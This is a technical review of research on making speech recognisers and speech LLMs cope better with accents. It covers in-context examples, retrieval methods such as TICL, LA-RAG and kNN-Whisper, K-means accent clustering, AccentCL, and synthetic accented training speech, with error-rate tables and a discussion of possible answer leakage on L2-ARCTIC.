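These are word error rates, and the examples raised them in five of the six cases. A model can evidently rate the correct transcript as more plausible without being able to produce it. Li and Niehues therefore gave the models the easier task of helping to choose among ten transcripts from another recogniser, which they had trained on each language. With Qwen3-Omni, the error rate fell from 42.1% to 40.7% for Khinalug, from 31.4% to 30.0% for Mboshi and from 17.3% to 17.2% for Kichwa.

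They also compared how much the models relied on the transcripts and the audio in the examples. With ten examples, Phi-4 gave 65% of its attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt contributes) to the transcripts and 35% to the audio, although the audio took up about three times as much space. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a model uses, so they also swapped parts of one example for the correct answer. Swapping in the correct text cut the perplexity from 68 to 9, but the matching audio only cut it to 67.

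The same reliance on text may limit adaptation to accents, because the useful information is in how the sound corresponds to the text. Roll and colleagues always supplied both audio and transcripts, so their experiment does not show how much Phi-4 learned from the sound. Phi-4 may also be worse at learning from sound than newer models. In Li and Niehues' tests, adding audio to the example transcripts helped Phi-4 mainly with three or fewer examples, but generally helped Qwen3-Omni even with many more.

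### What the method needs in practice

The main requirement is a set of correct transcripts. Human listeners do not need them. Bradlow and colleagues found that people adapted to accented speech even when it played in the background while they did a puzzle. A new user of a dictation program or a personal assistant could read a dozen set sentences aloud, so the correct text would already be known. This would not work for captioning a stranger's speech or transcribing a phone call.

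A system could use its own earlier transcripts instead, but these contain the most errors for the speakers who most need help. Li and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-Omni recognised a particular name or term in conversations they built from synthetic speech. It recognised 74.0% with no history, but only 67.6% when the earlier transcript and the assistant's reply both contained the wrong word. After training, it recognised 82.8% when it received the earlier recording in place of the faulty transcript, even though the reply was still wrong. Such training could remove the need for correct transcripts during use, but it first requires a large collection of transcribed speech.

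The twelve examples also add about 50 seconds of audio to the prompt, while the recording to be transcribed may last only four seconds. The system has to process the examples again for each new recording unless it stores the results.

Developers also need to consider every group when choosing the number of examples. The error rate for US speakers was 1.5% with four examples and no lower with twelve, so a developer who tested only on them might stop at four. But with four examples, the error rate for Korean speakers was 14.9%, compared with 4.2% with no examples.

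## Retrieving examples that resemble the new recording

Roll and colleagues picked their examples at random from one speaker or accent group, so somebody first had to transcribe recordings from that speaker or group. A system could instead search a large pool of transcribed recordings by many people for the ones most like the new recording. *TICL* (Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) proposed searching for examples with similar wording. In tests on accented English, children's speech and several languages, retrieved examples lowered the word error rate by up to 84.7% in relative terms. Roll and colleagues' twelve random examples lowered it by 19.7% on average. However, on L2-ARCTIC, one of the test collections in *TICL*, much of any improvement may come from examples that contained the correct transcript.

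### One sentence through TICL

TICL searches for nearest neighbours, the items in a collection whose embeddings are closest to a given embedding. Suppose a speaker from Tennessee says "he took the bet before the race", and "bet" sounds close to "bait" to other Americans.

1. **Draft transcript.** An ordinary recogniser writes "he took the bait before the race".
2. **Text embedding.** A text encoder turns the draft into a vector and scales it to a length of 1. It has already done the same for every transcript in the pool.
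3. **Nearest neighbours.** The system measures the distance between the draft's vector and each of the others, and keeps the closest few. They might include "she lost a bet on the last race" and "he took his seat before the race".
4. **Prompt.** The recordings of those sentences go into the prompt with their correct transcripts, followed by the new recording. The draft is left out, because its only purpose is to guide the search.
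5. **Final transcript.** The speech LLM writes "he took the bet before the race".

In Zheng, Yegorova and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *TICL+*, a follow-up on children's speech, the distance in step 3 appears as

$$r(i) = \lVert \bar{z}^* - \bar{z}^{(i)} \rVert_2$$

where $\bar{z}^*$ is the draft's vector and $\bar{z}^{(i)}$ is the vector of transcript *i* in the pool.

No model needs further training, and the speaker does not have to supply transcripts. But the system must process each recording twice, once for the draft and once for the final version.

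The examples could make "bet" a more likely word, and if their speakers share the new speaker's accent, they could also show the model how that accent sounds. Only the second effect is adaptation to an accent. A mistake in the draft can mislead the search. The word "bait" might bring up "he put the bait on the hook", which would make the model more likely to repeat the error.

### Did the prompt contain the answer?

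Most of L2-ARCTIC's 24 speakers read the same list of about 1,100 sentences, so the corpus contains up to 23 other people's recordings of almost any test sentence. A search by wording will rank these recordings first unless the researchers remove them, and all four examples could be recordings of the test sentence. Zheng and colleagues do not mention removing them. Roll and colleagues removed them, and their twelve examples lowered Phi-4's error rate on L2-ARCTIC by only 0.3 points. However, they chose their examples at random, so this result does not show how much shared sentences affect a search by wording.

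TICL also got better results when it searched for examples by wording than by speaker identity. This would make sense if the models were copying, because other recordings of the same speaker would reveal more about that person's accent but would rarely include the test sentence.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the method with poor draft transcripts and concluded that it is robust. Shared sentences could explain this result too. A draft with two or three wrong words is usually still closer to the sentence it came from than to any of the other thousand or so on the list, so the search would still find the right sentence. The same mistakes could do more harm in a pool without that sentence.

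Meng and colleagues provide the best available check because they tested models on L2-ARCTIC both with and without the answer in the prompt. In the first test, they gave each model the test recording and its correct transcript as an example, then asked it to transcribe the same recording. In the second, they excluded identical sentences and retrieved four examples from the same speaker by word overlap, giving rarer words more weight. They ran this retrieval once with a draft transcript, as a real system would, and once with the correct one. The table shows word error rates.

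| Model | No examples | Retrieved with a draft | Retrieved with the correct transcript | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 7.8% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Canary | 6.8% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Canary-Qwen | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6.7% | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 0.1% |

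Every model copied the correct transcript almost perfectly when the examples included it. Error rates were only slightly higher when the example was a recording of a different person reading the same sentence, which is what TICL's search would probably find. When the examples didn't include the correct transcript, retrieval with a draft transcript lowered error rates by 17% to 23%. The largest reduction that Zheng and colleagues report for TICL is 84.7%.

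The comparison is rough, because 84.7% is the best result from all of TICL's tests, which also covered other languages and children's speech. The methods also differ, because Meng and colleagues searched only one speaker's recordings and matched words instead of embeddings. A larger pool might have given them better examples. Even so, a reduction on L2-ARCTIC far above 23% would be hard to explain without shared sentences. Running TICL with and without the identical sentences would show how much they contribute.

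Much of the remaining 17% to 23% does not depend on retrieval, because random examples from the same speaker had already helped. Choosing examples by wording lowered error rates by only a further 3% to 12%, partly because the draft transcripts contained errors. For Phi-4, retrieval with the correct transcript would have removed 2.1 points of error, compared with 1.3 with a draft.

Copying can be acceptable when thousands of people give a device the same few hundred commands, since a pool containing those commands is a sensible way to recognise them. Copying would be a serious problem in a language test, where the software needs to detect that a speaker said something other than the expected sentence.

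### Children's speech and Common Voice

Later papers from the same group test TICL on other recordings instead of L2-ARCTIC. TICL+ covers four collections of children's speech and adds a second step to the search. The search first finds the 300 transcripts closest in wording, then picks the recordings among them that sound most like the new one. The table gives Phi-4's word error rates with the best number of examples for each method.

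| Collection | Type of speech | No examples | TICL | TICL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Science Tutor | Conversation | 12.8% | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| Edmonton Narrative Norms | Storytelling | 14.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| OGI Kids' Speech | Reading and answers to prompts | 16.2% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Redmond Sentence Recall | Repeating set sentences | 20.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |

TICL nearly halved the error rate on OGI, where much of the speech is read aloud, but lowered it by less than a tenth on conversation and storytelling. One would expect this pattern if most of the improvement comes from words that the retrieved examples share with the new recording. Zheng and colleagues themselves suggest that overlapping words already help a great deal in read or structured speech.

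The Redmond recordings do not fit this pattern. The children all repeat sentences from a script, so the search should often find another child saying the same sentence, yet TICL helped very little. Perhaps this is because a five-year-old may change or drop words. If the reference transcript records what the child actually said, another child's version of the sentence may not match it. Adding similarity of sound to the search brought the error rate down to 12.2%, which suggests that the search then found children who spoke alike or made similar mistakes.

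Common Voice is a useful comparison because different people read different sentences. In *FSA-GRPO*, Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni three retrieved examples before any extra training. Its error rate rose from 8.6% to 9.4% on the English recordings, and it also rose for the other five Common Voice languages they tested. But the effect varies with the setup. On German, retrieved examples raised the model's error rate from 8.1% to 8.7% in *FSA-GRPO* but lowered it from 8.3% to 7.5% in *MetaSICL* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The reduction in *MetaSICL* is still much smaller than TICL's largest.

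After the *FSA-GRPO* training, three examples lowered the English error rate from 6.1% to 5.8% instead of raising it. Copying was a risk here too, so the researchers capped the reward for similarity to the best example. Otherwise, a model could earn that reward most easily by repeating the example word for word.

The training did not prevent every failure. On FLEURS, a multilingual test set, giving the original model three examples raised its character error rate from 15.8% to 73.7% for Mandarin and from 41.6% to 73.3% for Cantonese. The trained model did even worse with examples, at over 80% for both. The examples may have led the models to use spacing or a script that did not match the references. Such large increases probably have little to do with recognising sounds.

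### Shared words or shared meaning

Sentences with similar text embeddings often share words as well as meaning. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) separated these two kinds of similarity. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues used the model SpiritLM for the reverse task, reading text aloud, and gave it one example before each sentence. For the sentence "a secretary forgets a cousin", an example might share the word "cousin", contain the related word "uncle", or have nothing in common with it.

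Examples with the same words improved the output more than unrelated examples did, but examples with related words did not. If this also applies to transcription, searching by meaning helps mainly when it happens to find examples with the same words. Meng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a plain word search worked and a search for similar sequences of speech sounds worked almost as well.

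Pouw and colleagues also investigated how SpiritLM learns from examples. Induction heads are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. When the researchers disabled the strongest of these heads, SpiritLM could no longer learn from examples at all. So in this model, learning from examples depends on copying, even when the example does not contain the answer. The experiment used synthetic voices and tested speech output, so it is only indirect evidence about recognition.

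### Searching by sound

Searching by sound is the older approach. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used it to adapt Whisper to Chinese dialects in *Can Whisper perform speech-based in-context learning?* They averaged an encoder's vectors over each whole recording and chose the examples whose averages were closest to the new recording's. M2R-Whisper (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines whole-sentence examples of this kind with retrieval of individual tokens, and it improved recognition of Mandarin and its regional varieties.

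Averaging over a whole recording loses most of the detail about individual sounds. *Enhancing LLM-based ASR Accuracy with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes LA-RAG, a system that keeps this detail. It first aligns each training recording with its transcript and stores each text token with its matching speech vector.

For a new recording, Whisper produces five candidate transcripts. Suppose the sentence about the race were in LA-RAG's language, and the candidates agreed on every word except "bet" and "bait". The system ignores the words they agree on and searches for stored sounds that resemble the uncertain one. It finds up to 128 matches and groups them by the recording they came from. Each recording's score is the sum of its similarities:

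$$\text{Score}(\hat{x}, x) = \sum_{i \in N_x} d\big(f(\hat{x}_t), k_i\big)$$

Here $f(\hat{x}_t)$ is the vector for an uncertain sound in the new recording, $k_i$ is a stored vector, *d* is their cosine similarity, and $N_x$ contains the matches from recording *x*. Llama 3, a language model, receives the best-scoring recordings and their transcripts, along with the new recording and the five candidates. If Tennesseans in the pool often say "bet" with this vowel, the examples should include that pronunciation.

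Unlike TICL, LA-RAG needs training. Li and colleagues trained a projector and a LoRA adapter so that the language model could connect the speech vectors with text. They tested the system on standard Mandarin and four regional varieties from KeSpeech. The middle column shows an earlier system that gives an LLM the audio and the candidate transcripts but no retrieved examples. All figures are character error rates.

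| Variety | Whisper alone | LLM without retrieval | LA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mandarin | 12.2% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Jianghuai | 43.9% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Jilu | 31.6% | 30.9% | 30.4% |
| Zhongyuan | 34.0% | 33.5% | 32.0% |
| Southwestern | 31.4% | 31.1% | 29.6% |

LA-RAG narrowed the gap with standard Mandarin for all four varieties, both in percentage points and as a ratio. For Jianghuai, the worst-served variety, the gap fell from 31.8 to 29.9 points and the ratio from 3.6 to 3.5. Few methods tested on accents or dialects have reduced both measures so consistently, but the improvement is small, and the system would still get about four in ten characters wrong for Jianghuai speakers.

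A better base model makes a much bigger difference. Li, Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni two years later, and its error rate across KeSpeech's accents was 6.6% before they gave it any examples or training.

LA-RAG's results also seem to contradict TICL's on the best way to search. Li and colleagues tried several methods within the same system:

| How the system chose examples | Jianghuai | Jilu |
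|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.5% | 31.4% |
| By the text of the draft | 42.7% | 31.1% |
| By an average over the whole recording | 42.4% | 30.8% |
| By the draft converted to speech sounds | 42.4% | 30.8% |
| By individual sounds (LA-RAG) | 41.8% | 30.4% |

Searching by text was the least effective method apart from random choice. Li and colleagues explain that draft transcripts of accented speech contain too many errors. Whisper got 44% of the characters in Jianghuai speech wrong, whereas drafts of L2-ARCTIC sentences are mostly correct. Text search is therefore least reliable for speakers whose accents cause the most errors. Zheng and colleagues took a similar view of children's speech, so TICL+ also compares sounds.

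Another way to avoid the problem is to choose examples without a draft transcript. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a recogniser for over 1,600 languages that can also use examples from languages it has not learned. It chooses them with SONAR, an encoder that places speech and text in the same embedding space, so the system can compare a new recording directly with written transcripts.

The pool also has to include people who speak like the user. LA-RAG's stores for the regional varieties each held between 0.9 and 1.6 million tokens, compared with 12.7 million for standard Mandarin. The stores seem to have been separate, so a working system would first have to identify the speaker's variety, perhaps by sorting speakers into accent clusters.

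### Nearest neighbours at every word

Retrieved examples take up space in the prompt and influence the model only indirectly. *kNN For Whisper And Its Effect On Bias And Speaker Adaptation* (Nachesa and Niculae, 2024) instead uses retrieval to change the probability of each token as Whisper generates it.

They ran Whisper over a set of transcribed recordings. At each step they saved its hidden state, an internal vector that reflects both the audio and the text so far, together with the correct next token. When Whisper transcribes a new recording, the system looks up the *k* saved states closest to the current one. A neighbour at distance $d_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-d_i}$, and adding up the weights for each token gives a second set of probabilities. The system then mixes the two:

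$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(y)$$

Suppose Whisper has written "he took the" and slightly prefers "bait". The four nearest neighbours are three cases of "bet", at distances of 1, 1 and 2, and one of "bait", at a distance of 1. Their weights are 0.37, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.37, so "bet" receives 70% of the total. With λ = 0.4, the value that usually worked best, the probabilities are:

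| Next word | Whisper | Neighbours | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| bait | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 |

The mixture favours "bet". If Whisper had been 90% sure of "bait", the same neighbours would not have changed its choice.

The method lowered Whisper large-v3's word error rate from 16.7% to 14.5% on RixVox, a Swedish collection, but slightly raised it on English audiobooks, where Whisper already made very few errors. Nachesa and Niculae used the Swedish recordings to test whether the neighbours should come from the same speaker. For 33 speakers, they compared a personal store with a random one of the same size and with the full collection:

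| Store | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Random, same size as the personal store | 15.9% |
| Personal | 15.7% |
| Full collection | 13.9% |

A personal store was barely better than a random one, and the full store helped far more than either. This is probably because a larger store is more likely to contain the right words in a similar context. Nachesa and Niculae found neighbours whose surrounding text matched the new sentence for several words, and they suggest that some of the improvement comes from Whisper's ability to predict text. As with TICL, similar wording may help more than hearing the same speaker. However, the full store took about 75 seconds per file, compared with 7 for the small ones.

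They also measured the effect on different groups of Dutch speakers in Common Voice:

| Group | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 4.47% | 4.30% |
| Belgium | 5.30% | 4.97% |
| Men | 4.70% | 4.55% |
| Women | 4.69% | 4.27% |

The gap between Belgian and Netherlands speakers narrowed from 0.83 to 0.67 points, and the ratio fell from 1.19 to 1.16. The store contained about twenty times as many recordings from the Netherlands as from Belgium, so a larger share of the data does not explain why Belgian speakers benefited more. The improvement could still come from vocabulary, because the collection includes both Belgian and Netherlands Dutch words. The improvement is also small, at about one word in 300 for Belgian speakers.

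The results for gender and age were less favourable. Whisper had been almost equally accurate for men and women, but with neighbours it was 0.28 points more accurate for women. Errors fell for most age groups but rose for teenagers, who already had one of the highest error rates.

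## Grouping speakers by accent without labels

Retrieving examples from people who share the user's accent requires identifying those people, but few speech collections have reliable accent labels. In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition*, Kim, Lu and colleagues at Google (2024) used an algorithm to sort recordings into groups, then fine-tuned a recogniser on the group with Indian accents. This gave a relative 5.3% lower word error rate on Indian-accented speech than fine-tuning on randomly chosen speech. When they used labelled Indian speech to guide the search for recordings, the reduction was 10.0%.

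### Why accent labels are often wrong

Kim and colleagues trained their accent recogniser on Common Voice. They say its labels are based on where speakers live, so someone who moves from Mumbai to Chicago may keep an Indian accent but get a US label. The researchers listened to a sample of "US" recordings that their model had placed among the Indian ones, and all sounded more Indian than American.

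Asking speakers to name their own accent causes other problems. *Common Voice and accent choice* (Reid and Williams, 2023) found that Common Voice contributors describe their accents in diverse ways. *GLOBE* (2024), a collection drawn from Common Voice, removed unusable labels such as "not bad" and then used a classifier to fill in missing labels, which could have added new errors.

Even a correct label can be too broad. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), reviewers checked speakers' self-reported labels, but most of the "South African" speakers had Zulu as their main first language and few spoke Afrikaans. Tseng, Quamer and colleagues (2026), in *AccentCL*, point out that Southern and Northeastern US accents often differ more from each other than American and Canadian accents do.

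### K-means step by step

K-means is a standard algorithm for sorting embeddings into groups without labels. The developer chooses the number of groups, *K*, and the algorithm does the rest:

1. Place *K* points, called centroids, among the embeddings.
2. Assign each recording to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average position of its recordings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

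Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but one number per recording is enough to show the method. Suppose six recordings lie at 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, and two centroids start at 2 and 3. The first centroid gets the recordings at 1 and 2, and the second gets the other four. The centroids then move to 1.5 and 7.5. The recording at 3 is now closer to the first centroid, so it changes groups. The centroids move to 2 and 9, and the groups no longer change.

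A poor starting position can lead to poor groups. Kim and colleagues therefore chose the first centroid at random from the recordings, and each later one with probability

$$P(x) = \frac{D(x)^2}{\sum_{x'} D(x')^2}$$

where *D(x)* is the distance from recording *x* to the nearest centroid so far. If the first centroid is at 2, the recording at 10 is 64 times as likely to be the next one as the recording at 3.

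K-means uses only the embedding values, so it may group recordings by accent, voice or microphone, depending on which of these affects the embeddings most.

### Finding Indian-accented speech in a large pool

To get embeddings that reflect accent, Kim and colleagues trained a network to identify accents and averaged its output over each recording. When they trained it from scratch, its average accuracy across accents was only 32.2%. Starting from the encoder of a YouTube speech recogniser raised this to 72.4%, but accuracy was about 90% for some accents and below 50% for others. They then gave more weight during training to whichever accents the network identified least accurately. The average rose only to 73.4%, but the standard deviation in accuracy across accents fell from 17.6 to 9.8 points.

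The clustering experiment left Indian accents out of the network's training. The network could not output the label "Indian", but its embeddings of Indian-accented speech still lay close together, and K-means separated them from the rest. The method is only partly free of labels, because the network learned from labelled examples of other accents. Somebody also has to identify the Indian group, since K-means does not name its groups.

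The researchers used both versions of the network to search a large pool of transcribed YouTube speech. They took a recogniser trained on audiobooks and fine-tuned it on similar numbers of recordings chosen in different ways, adding some US speech each time. The table shows word error rates on Indian-accented speech.

| Speech used for fine-tuning | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 36.8% |
| YouTube speech without Indian accents | 16.2% |
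| Random YouTube speech | 15.2% |
| Indian accents found with K-means | 14.4% |
| Indian accents found with labels | 13.7% |

Most of the improvement came simply from using YouTube speech. Even YouTube speech without Indian accents more than halved the error rate, whereas choosing recordings with K-means lowered it by only 0.8 points compared with choosing them at random. If the test used the 708 Indian-accented recordings in the team's Common Voice test set, at around ten words each, those 0.8 points amount to roughly 60 words. The paper gives no results from repeated training runs, so the 5.3% gain could partly be due to chance.

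However, the method did narrow the accent gap. The error rate for US accents stayed at about 12% whichever YouTube recordings the researchers used, while the rate for Indian accents fell, so both the difference and the ratio between the two rates shrank.

The pool already had transcripts, which many collections of accented speech lack. A developer could use machine transcripts instead, but training on these can make recognition much worse. In *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation*, Lei, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older recogniser on 30,000 machine transcripts of Indian-accented English, and its error rate rose from 14.9% to 30.1%. The error rate fell to 12.7% when they used about 1,750 transcripts that an automatic check rated as reliable. The check mattered less for a newer recogniser on L2-ARCTIC, where the error rate was 17.2%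 with selected recordings and 17.5% with random ones.

### Meta's clusters and the privacy argument

In *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering*, Veliche and Fung (2023) at Meta used K-means to improve recognition for underserved groups. Privacy rules barred them from using demographic labels, zip codes or speaker embeddings as inputs to the recogniser.

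Researchers cut 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos into ten-second pieces and computed an embedding for each with a model designed to tell speakers apart. They used k-means to sort the pieces into 50 clusters and gave the recogniser the cluster number as an extra input during training. For a tenth of the training examples, they replaced this number with "unknown". In use, the recogniser receives "unknown" for every recording, so the system never has to compute a speaker embedding for a user.

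Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023) presents the lack of insight into the clusters as a privacy benefit, but this lack of insight also makes it harder to tell whether a cluster represents an accent. The privacy protection is also only partial, because the team still had to compute speaker embeddings for the training videos.

The researchers tested the method on voice commands from 867 people:

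| Group | Without clusters | With clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Native, Northeastern US | 7.25% | 6.90% |
| Native, Southern US | 7.42% | 6.86% |
| Native, outside the US | 11.16% | 10.36% |
| Non-native | 8.52% | 8.44% |
| White | 6.15% | 5.79% |
| Black | 8.65% | 8.31% |

Every group's error rate fell, but not every gap narrowed. Southern speakers caught up with Northeastern ones, and the gap for native speakers from outside the US narrowed. Non-native speakers gained almost nothing and fell further behind. The gap between Black and white speakers stayed at 2.5 points, and the ratio of their error rates rose slightly, from 1.41 to 1.44. Meta announced a 10% relative improvement, but no accent group in the table improved by more than 7.5%.

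Supplying the correct cluster number instead of "unknown" reduced error rates by a further 5% (relative) on average. Knowing a speaker's cluster can help, though the cluster may not correspond to an accent.

### Clusters of voices and microphones

When Veliche and Fung labelled some test recordings to see what the clusters contained, men and women formed the most distinct groups. Non-native speakers were fairly distinct from native speakers with British, Australian and similar accents, but accents within the US overlapped. These results are unsurprising because the embeddings came from a model trained to recognise individual voices. Pieces of the same video also share a microphone and a room, which could place them in the same cluster whatever the accent.

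A network trained on accent labels may still fail to recognise accents in new speakers. *AccentBox* (Zhong, Richmond and colleagues, 2024) found that a widely used accent dataset had the same speakers in its training and test sets. A classifier for 13 English accents was right 96% of the time for speakers in its training data but only 43% of the time for new ones, because it had largely memorised which voice went with which accent.

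Zhong and colleagues reduced this effect by shrinking the embedding to 64 numbers, which leaves less room for details of the voice, and by penalising the network when its embeddings revealed who was speaking. Accuracy rose to 56% on new speakers and fell to 62% on familiar ones. *Robust Accent Identification via Voice Conversion and Non-Timbral Embeddings* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy on new speakers further, to 66%, by adding copies of the training recordings converted into other people's voices. The same accent then occurred with several voices, so the voice was a less useful clue. The classifier was still wrong for about a third of new recordings.

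### Adding new accents with AccentCL

Tseng and colleagues addressed differences between recordings as well as the problem of adding an accent to an existing classifier. AccentCL starts with five broad groups of English accents and uses embeddings from Whisper's frozen encoder. Its training includes a penalty for placing the same accent in different positions depending on the collection it came from:

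$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{(y,d) \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert \mu_{y,d} - \mu_y \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_{y,d}$ is the average embedding of accent *y* in collection *d*, $\mu_y$ is the accent's average over all collections, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of accent and collection pairs in a training batch. On two collections not used in training, the penalty raised accuracy averaged over accents from 72.8% to 79.6%.

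The penalty works only for accents that occur in at least two collections. If all the Scottish speech comes from one studio, the network can't learn to separate the accent from the studio. Some differences between collections remained in AccentCL's embeddings, but they were less obvious than in those of an earlier classifier, Voxlect, which split Australian speech into several clusters by collection. Developers could use a small labelled sample to check K-means clusters for the same fault.

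A classifier trained only on a new accent quickly loses accuracy on the old ones. When Tseng and colleagues added Spanish-accented English this way, average accuracy on the five original groups fell from 77.1% to 0.3%. AccentCL avoids this by keeping up to 2,000 recordings of each old group, about a tenth of the original data, and penalising changes in how the classifier labels them. With AccentCL, accuracy on the original groups was 77.3%, and the F1 score for Spanish accents, which accounts for both missed recordings and false alarms, was 83.3%.

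Adding Chinese-accented English next was harder. The F1 score for the new accent was 61.8%, compared with 70.3% when the researchers retrained on all the data. They tried only one order of accents, with one training run for each step.

AccentCL identifies accents without transcribing speech, and it needs labels for every accent it adds. K-means might complement it by finding a group of similar speakers for a person to check and name before AccentCL learns to recognise the group.

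### Retrieving examples from the speaker's cluster

A speech LLM could combine clustering with retrieval. The developer clusters a pool of transcribed recordings in advance. When someone new speaks, the system averages the embeddings of a few of their recordings and finds the cluster with the nearest centroid. It then searches only that cluster for examples with similar wording or sounds, and puts them in the prompt. No published speech LLM appears to do this.

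*Can Whisper perform speech-based in-context learning?* describes the closest published system, though that system uses Whisper, which has no separate LLM, and has to be told the dialect. For each recording of a telephone conversation, it finds the most similar speaker of that dialect, then the four most similar examples from that speaker. The average error rate fell by a relative 12.8%. The researchers did not compare this with a search through all speakers of the dialect, so it is unclear whether choosing a speaker first helped.

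They did test examples from the wrong group. The table shows the largest Whisper model's word error rates on single dialect words, with four examples in the prompt.

| Source of the examples | Chongqing dialect | Guangzhou dialect |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 68.7% | 66.2% |
| Same speaker, same dialect | 49.7% | 27.3% |
| Different speaker, same dialect | 52.9% | 30.5% |
| Same speaker, standard Mandarin | 61.1% | 81.3% |

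Sharing a dialect mattered much more than sharing a speaker, which supports searching for examples within a dialect group. But for Guangzhou, a branch of Cantonese, Mandarin examples were worse than none, so putting a speaker in the wrong cluster could hurt performance. The Mandarin examples were also short sentences instead of single words, which may account for some of the difference. Accents of one language differ less than Cantonese and Mandarin do, so grouping speakers by accent would probably bring less benefit and less risk.

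Evidence that clusters help with accents is weaker. In *Pseudo2Real*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) adapted Whisper to African accents of English using machine transcripts, then adjusted its weights to correct for typical transcript errors. They calculated this correction in two ways, either once for all the training speakers or as the average of separate corrections for eight K-means clusters. With transcripts from the large Whisper model, the average error rate over five accents was 45.3% with the single correction and 41.9% with the clustered one. Most of the improvement came from Hausa speakers, whose error rate fell from 65.3% to 53.9%. But their error rate had been 55.0% before any correction, so clustering mainly undid the damage from the single correction. Every speaker received the same averaged correction, and the researchers leave choosing a cluster for each speaker to future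 work.

Searching within a cluster also means searching a smaller pool, and in Nachesa and Niculae's Swedish experiment a smaller pool worked much less well than the full one. A fair test would therefore compare a cluster with both the full pool and a random subset of the same size as the cluster, and report the results for each accent. A system could also keep the full pool and use accent only to rank the examples, much as Zheng and colleagues' TICL+ uses acoustic similarity.

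## Adapting to an accent from a few recordings of one speaker

Retrieval and clustering both need a pool of transcribed speech in the user's accent, which many accents lack. Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, created training speech from ten recordings of one person, about 36 seconds in total. They adapted a speech synthesiser to the speaker, used a language model to edit the pronunciation, and fine-tuned a recogniser on the result. The recogniser's average word error rate fell by about a third for both accents tested, Indian and Korean. Speakers who supplied no recordings gained about as much as the one who did, or more.

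### One word through the phoneme edit

The synthesiser builds speech from phonemes, the separate sounds that make up a word. It also needs a duration, pitch and loudness for each phoneme, which the researchers took from an American speaker's CMU ARCTIC recordings. In their example, the word "will" has these values:

| | First sound | Second sound | Third sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| American phonemes | W | IH | L |
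| Edited phonemes | V | IH | L |
| Duration | 116 ms | 81 ms | 81 ms |
| Pitch | 200 Hz | 200 Hz | 181 Hz |

1. **Adapt the synthesiser.** The researchers fine-tune its decoder, which turns phonemes into sound, on the ten recordings. Afterwards it can produce only that person's voice.
2. **Edit the phonemes.** OpenAI's GPT-5.1 changes the American sequence towards the target accent. For Indian English, it may replace the "w" of "will" with "v". It can also add, delete, split or merge phonemes.
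3. **Generate the audio.** "Will" still has three phonemes, so the system copies the American durations, pitch and loudness. The synthesiser then produces something like "vill" in the Indian speaker's voice.
4. **Train the recogniser.** The recogniser receives this audio with the transcript "will", so it can learn that a "v" sound sometimes corresponds to a written "w".

The method changes only pronunciation. The words and most of the rhythm still come from the American reader, so it can't teach a recogniser dialect vocabulary or grammar.

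### The recorded speaker and others with the same accent

Halychanskyi and colleagues fine-tuned the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 Base, a CTC model, on 500 synthetic sentences for each accent and tested it on real recordings of three speakers per accent from the L2-ARCTIC corpus. The synthesiser copied the voices of two speakers, labelled TNI and HKK in the corpus. The table shows word error rates.

| Speaker | Before training | Adapted voice, no edits | Adapted voice, edited phonemes | Real recordings |
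|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TNI (Indian, copied)** | 25.4% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| RRBI (Indian) | 25.3% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| SVBI (Indian) | 26.1% | 17.4% | 17.1% | 11.4% |
| **HKK (Korean, copied)** | 28.1% | 22.2% | 20.3% | 14.1% |
| YDCK (Korean) | 20.5% | 15.3% | 13.2% | 11.6% |
| YKWK (Korean) | 21.5% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 12.3% |

With edited phonemes, TNI's error rate fell by 6.5 points, compared with 10.7 and 9.0 for the other two Indian speakers. The error rates of all three Korean speakers fell by between 7 and 8 points. If the recogniser had mainly learned a voice, TNI and HKK should have improved the most.

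Synthetic training also opened a gap within the Indian group. TNI and RRBI started with almost identical error rates, but TNI's ended 4.3 points higher. The researchers tested the recogniser only on accented speech, so their results don't show whether the gap with American speakers narrowed.

### Does it matter which phonemes change?

Without any phoneme edits, the adapted voice alone accounts for about nine-tenths of the average gain for Indian speakers and three-quarters for Korean speakers.

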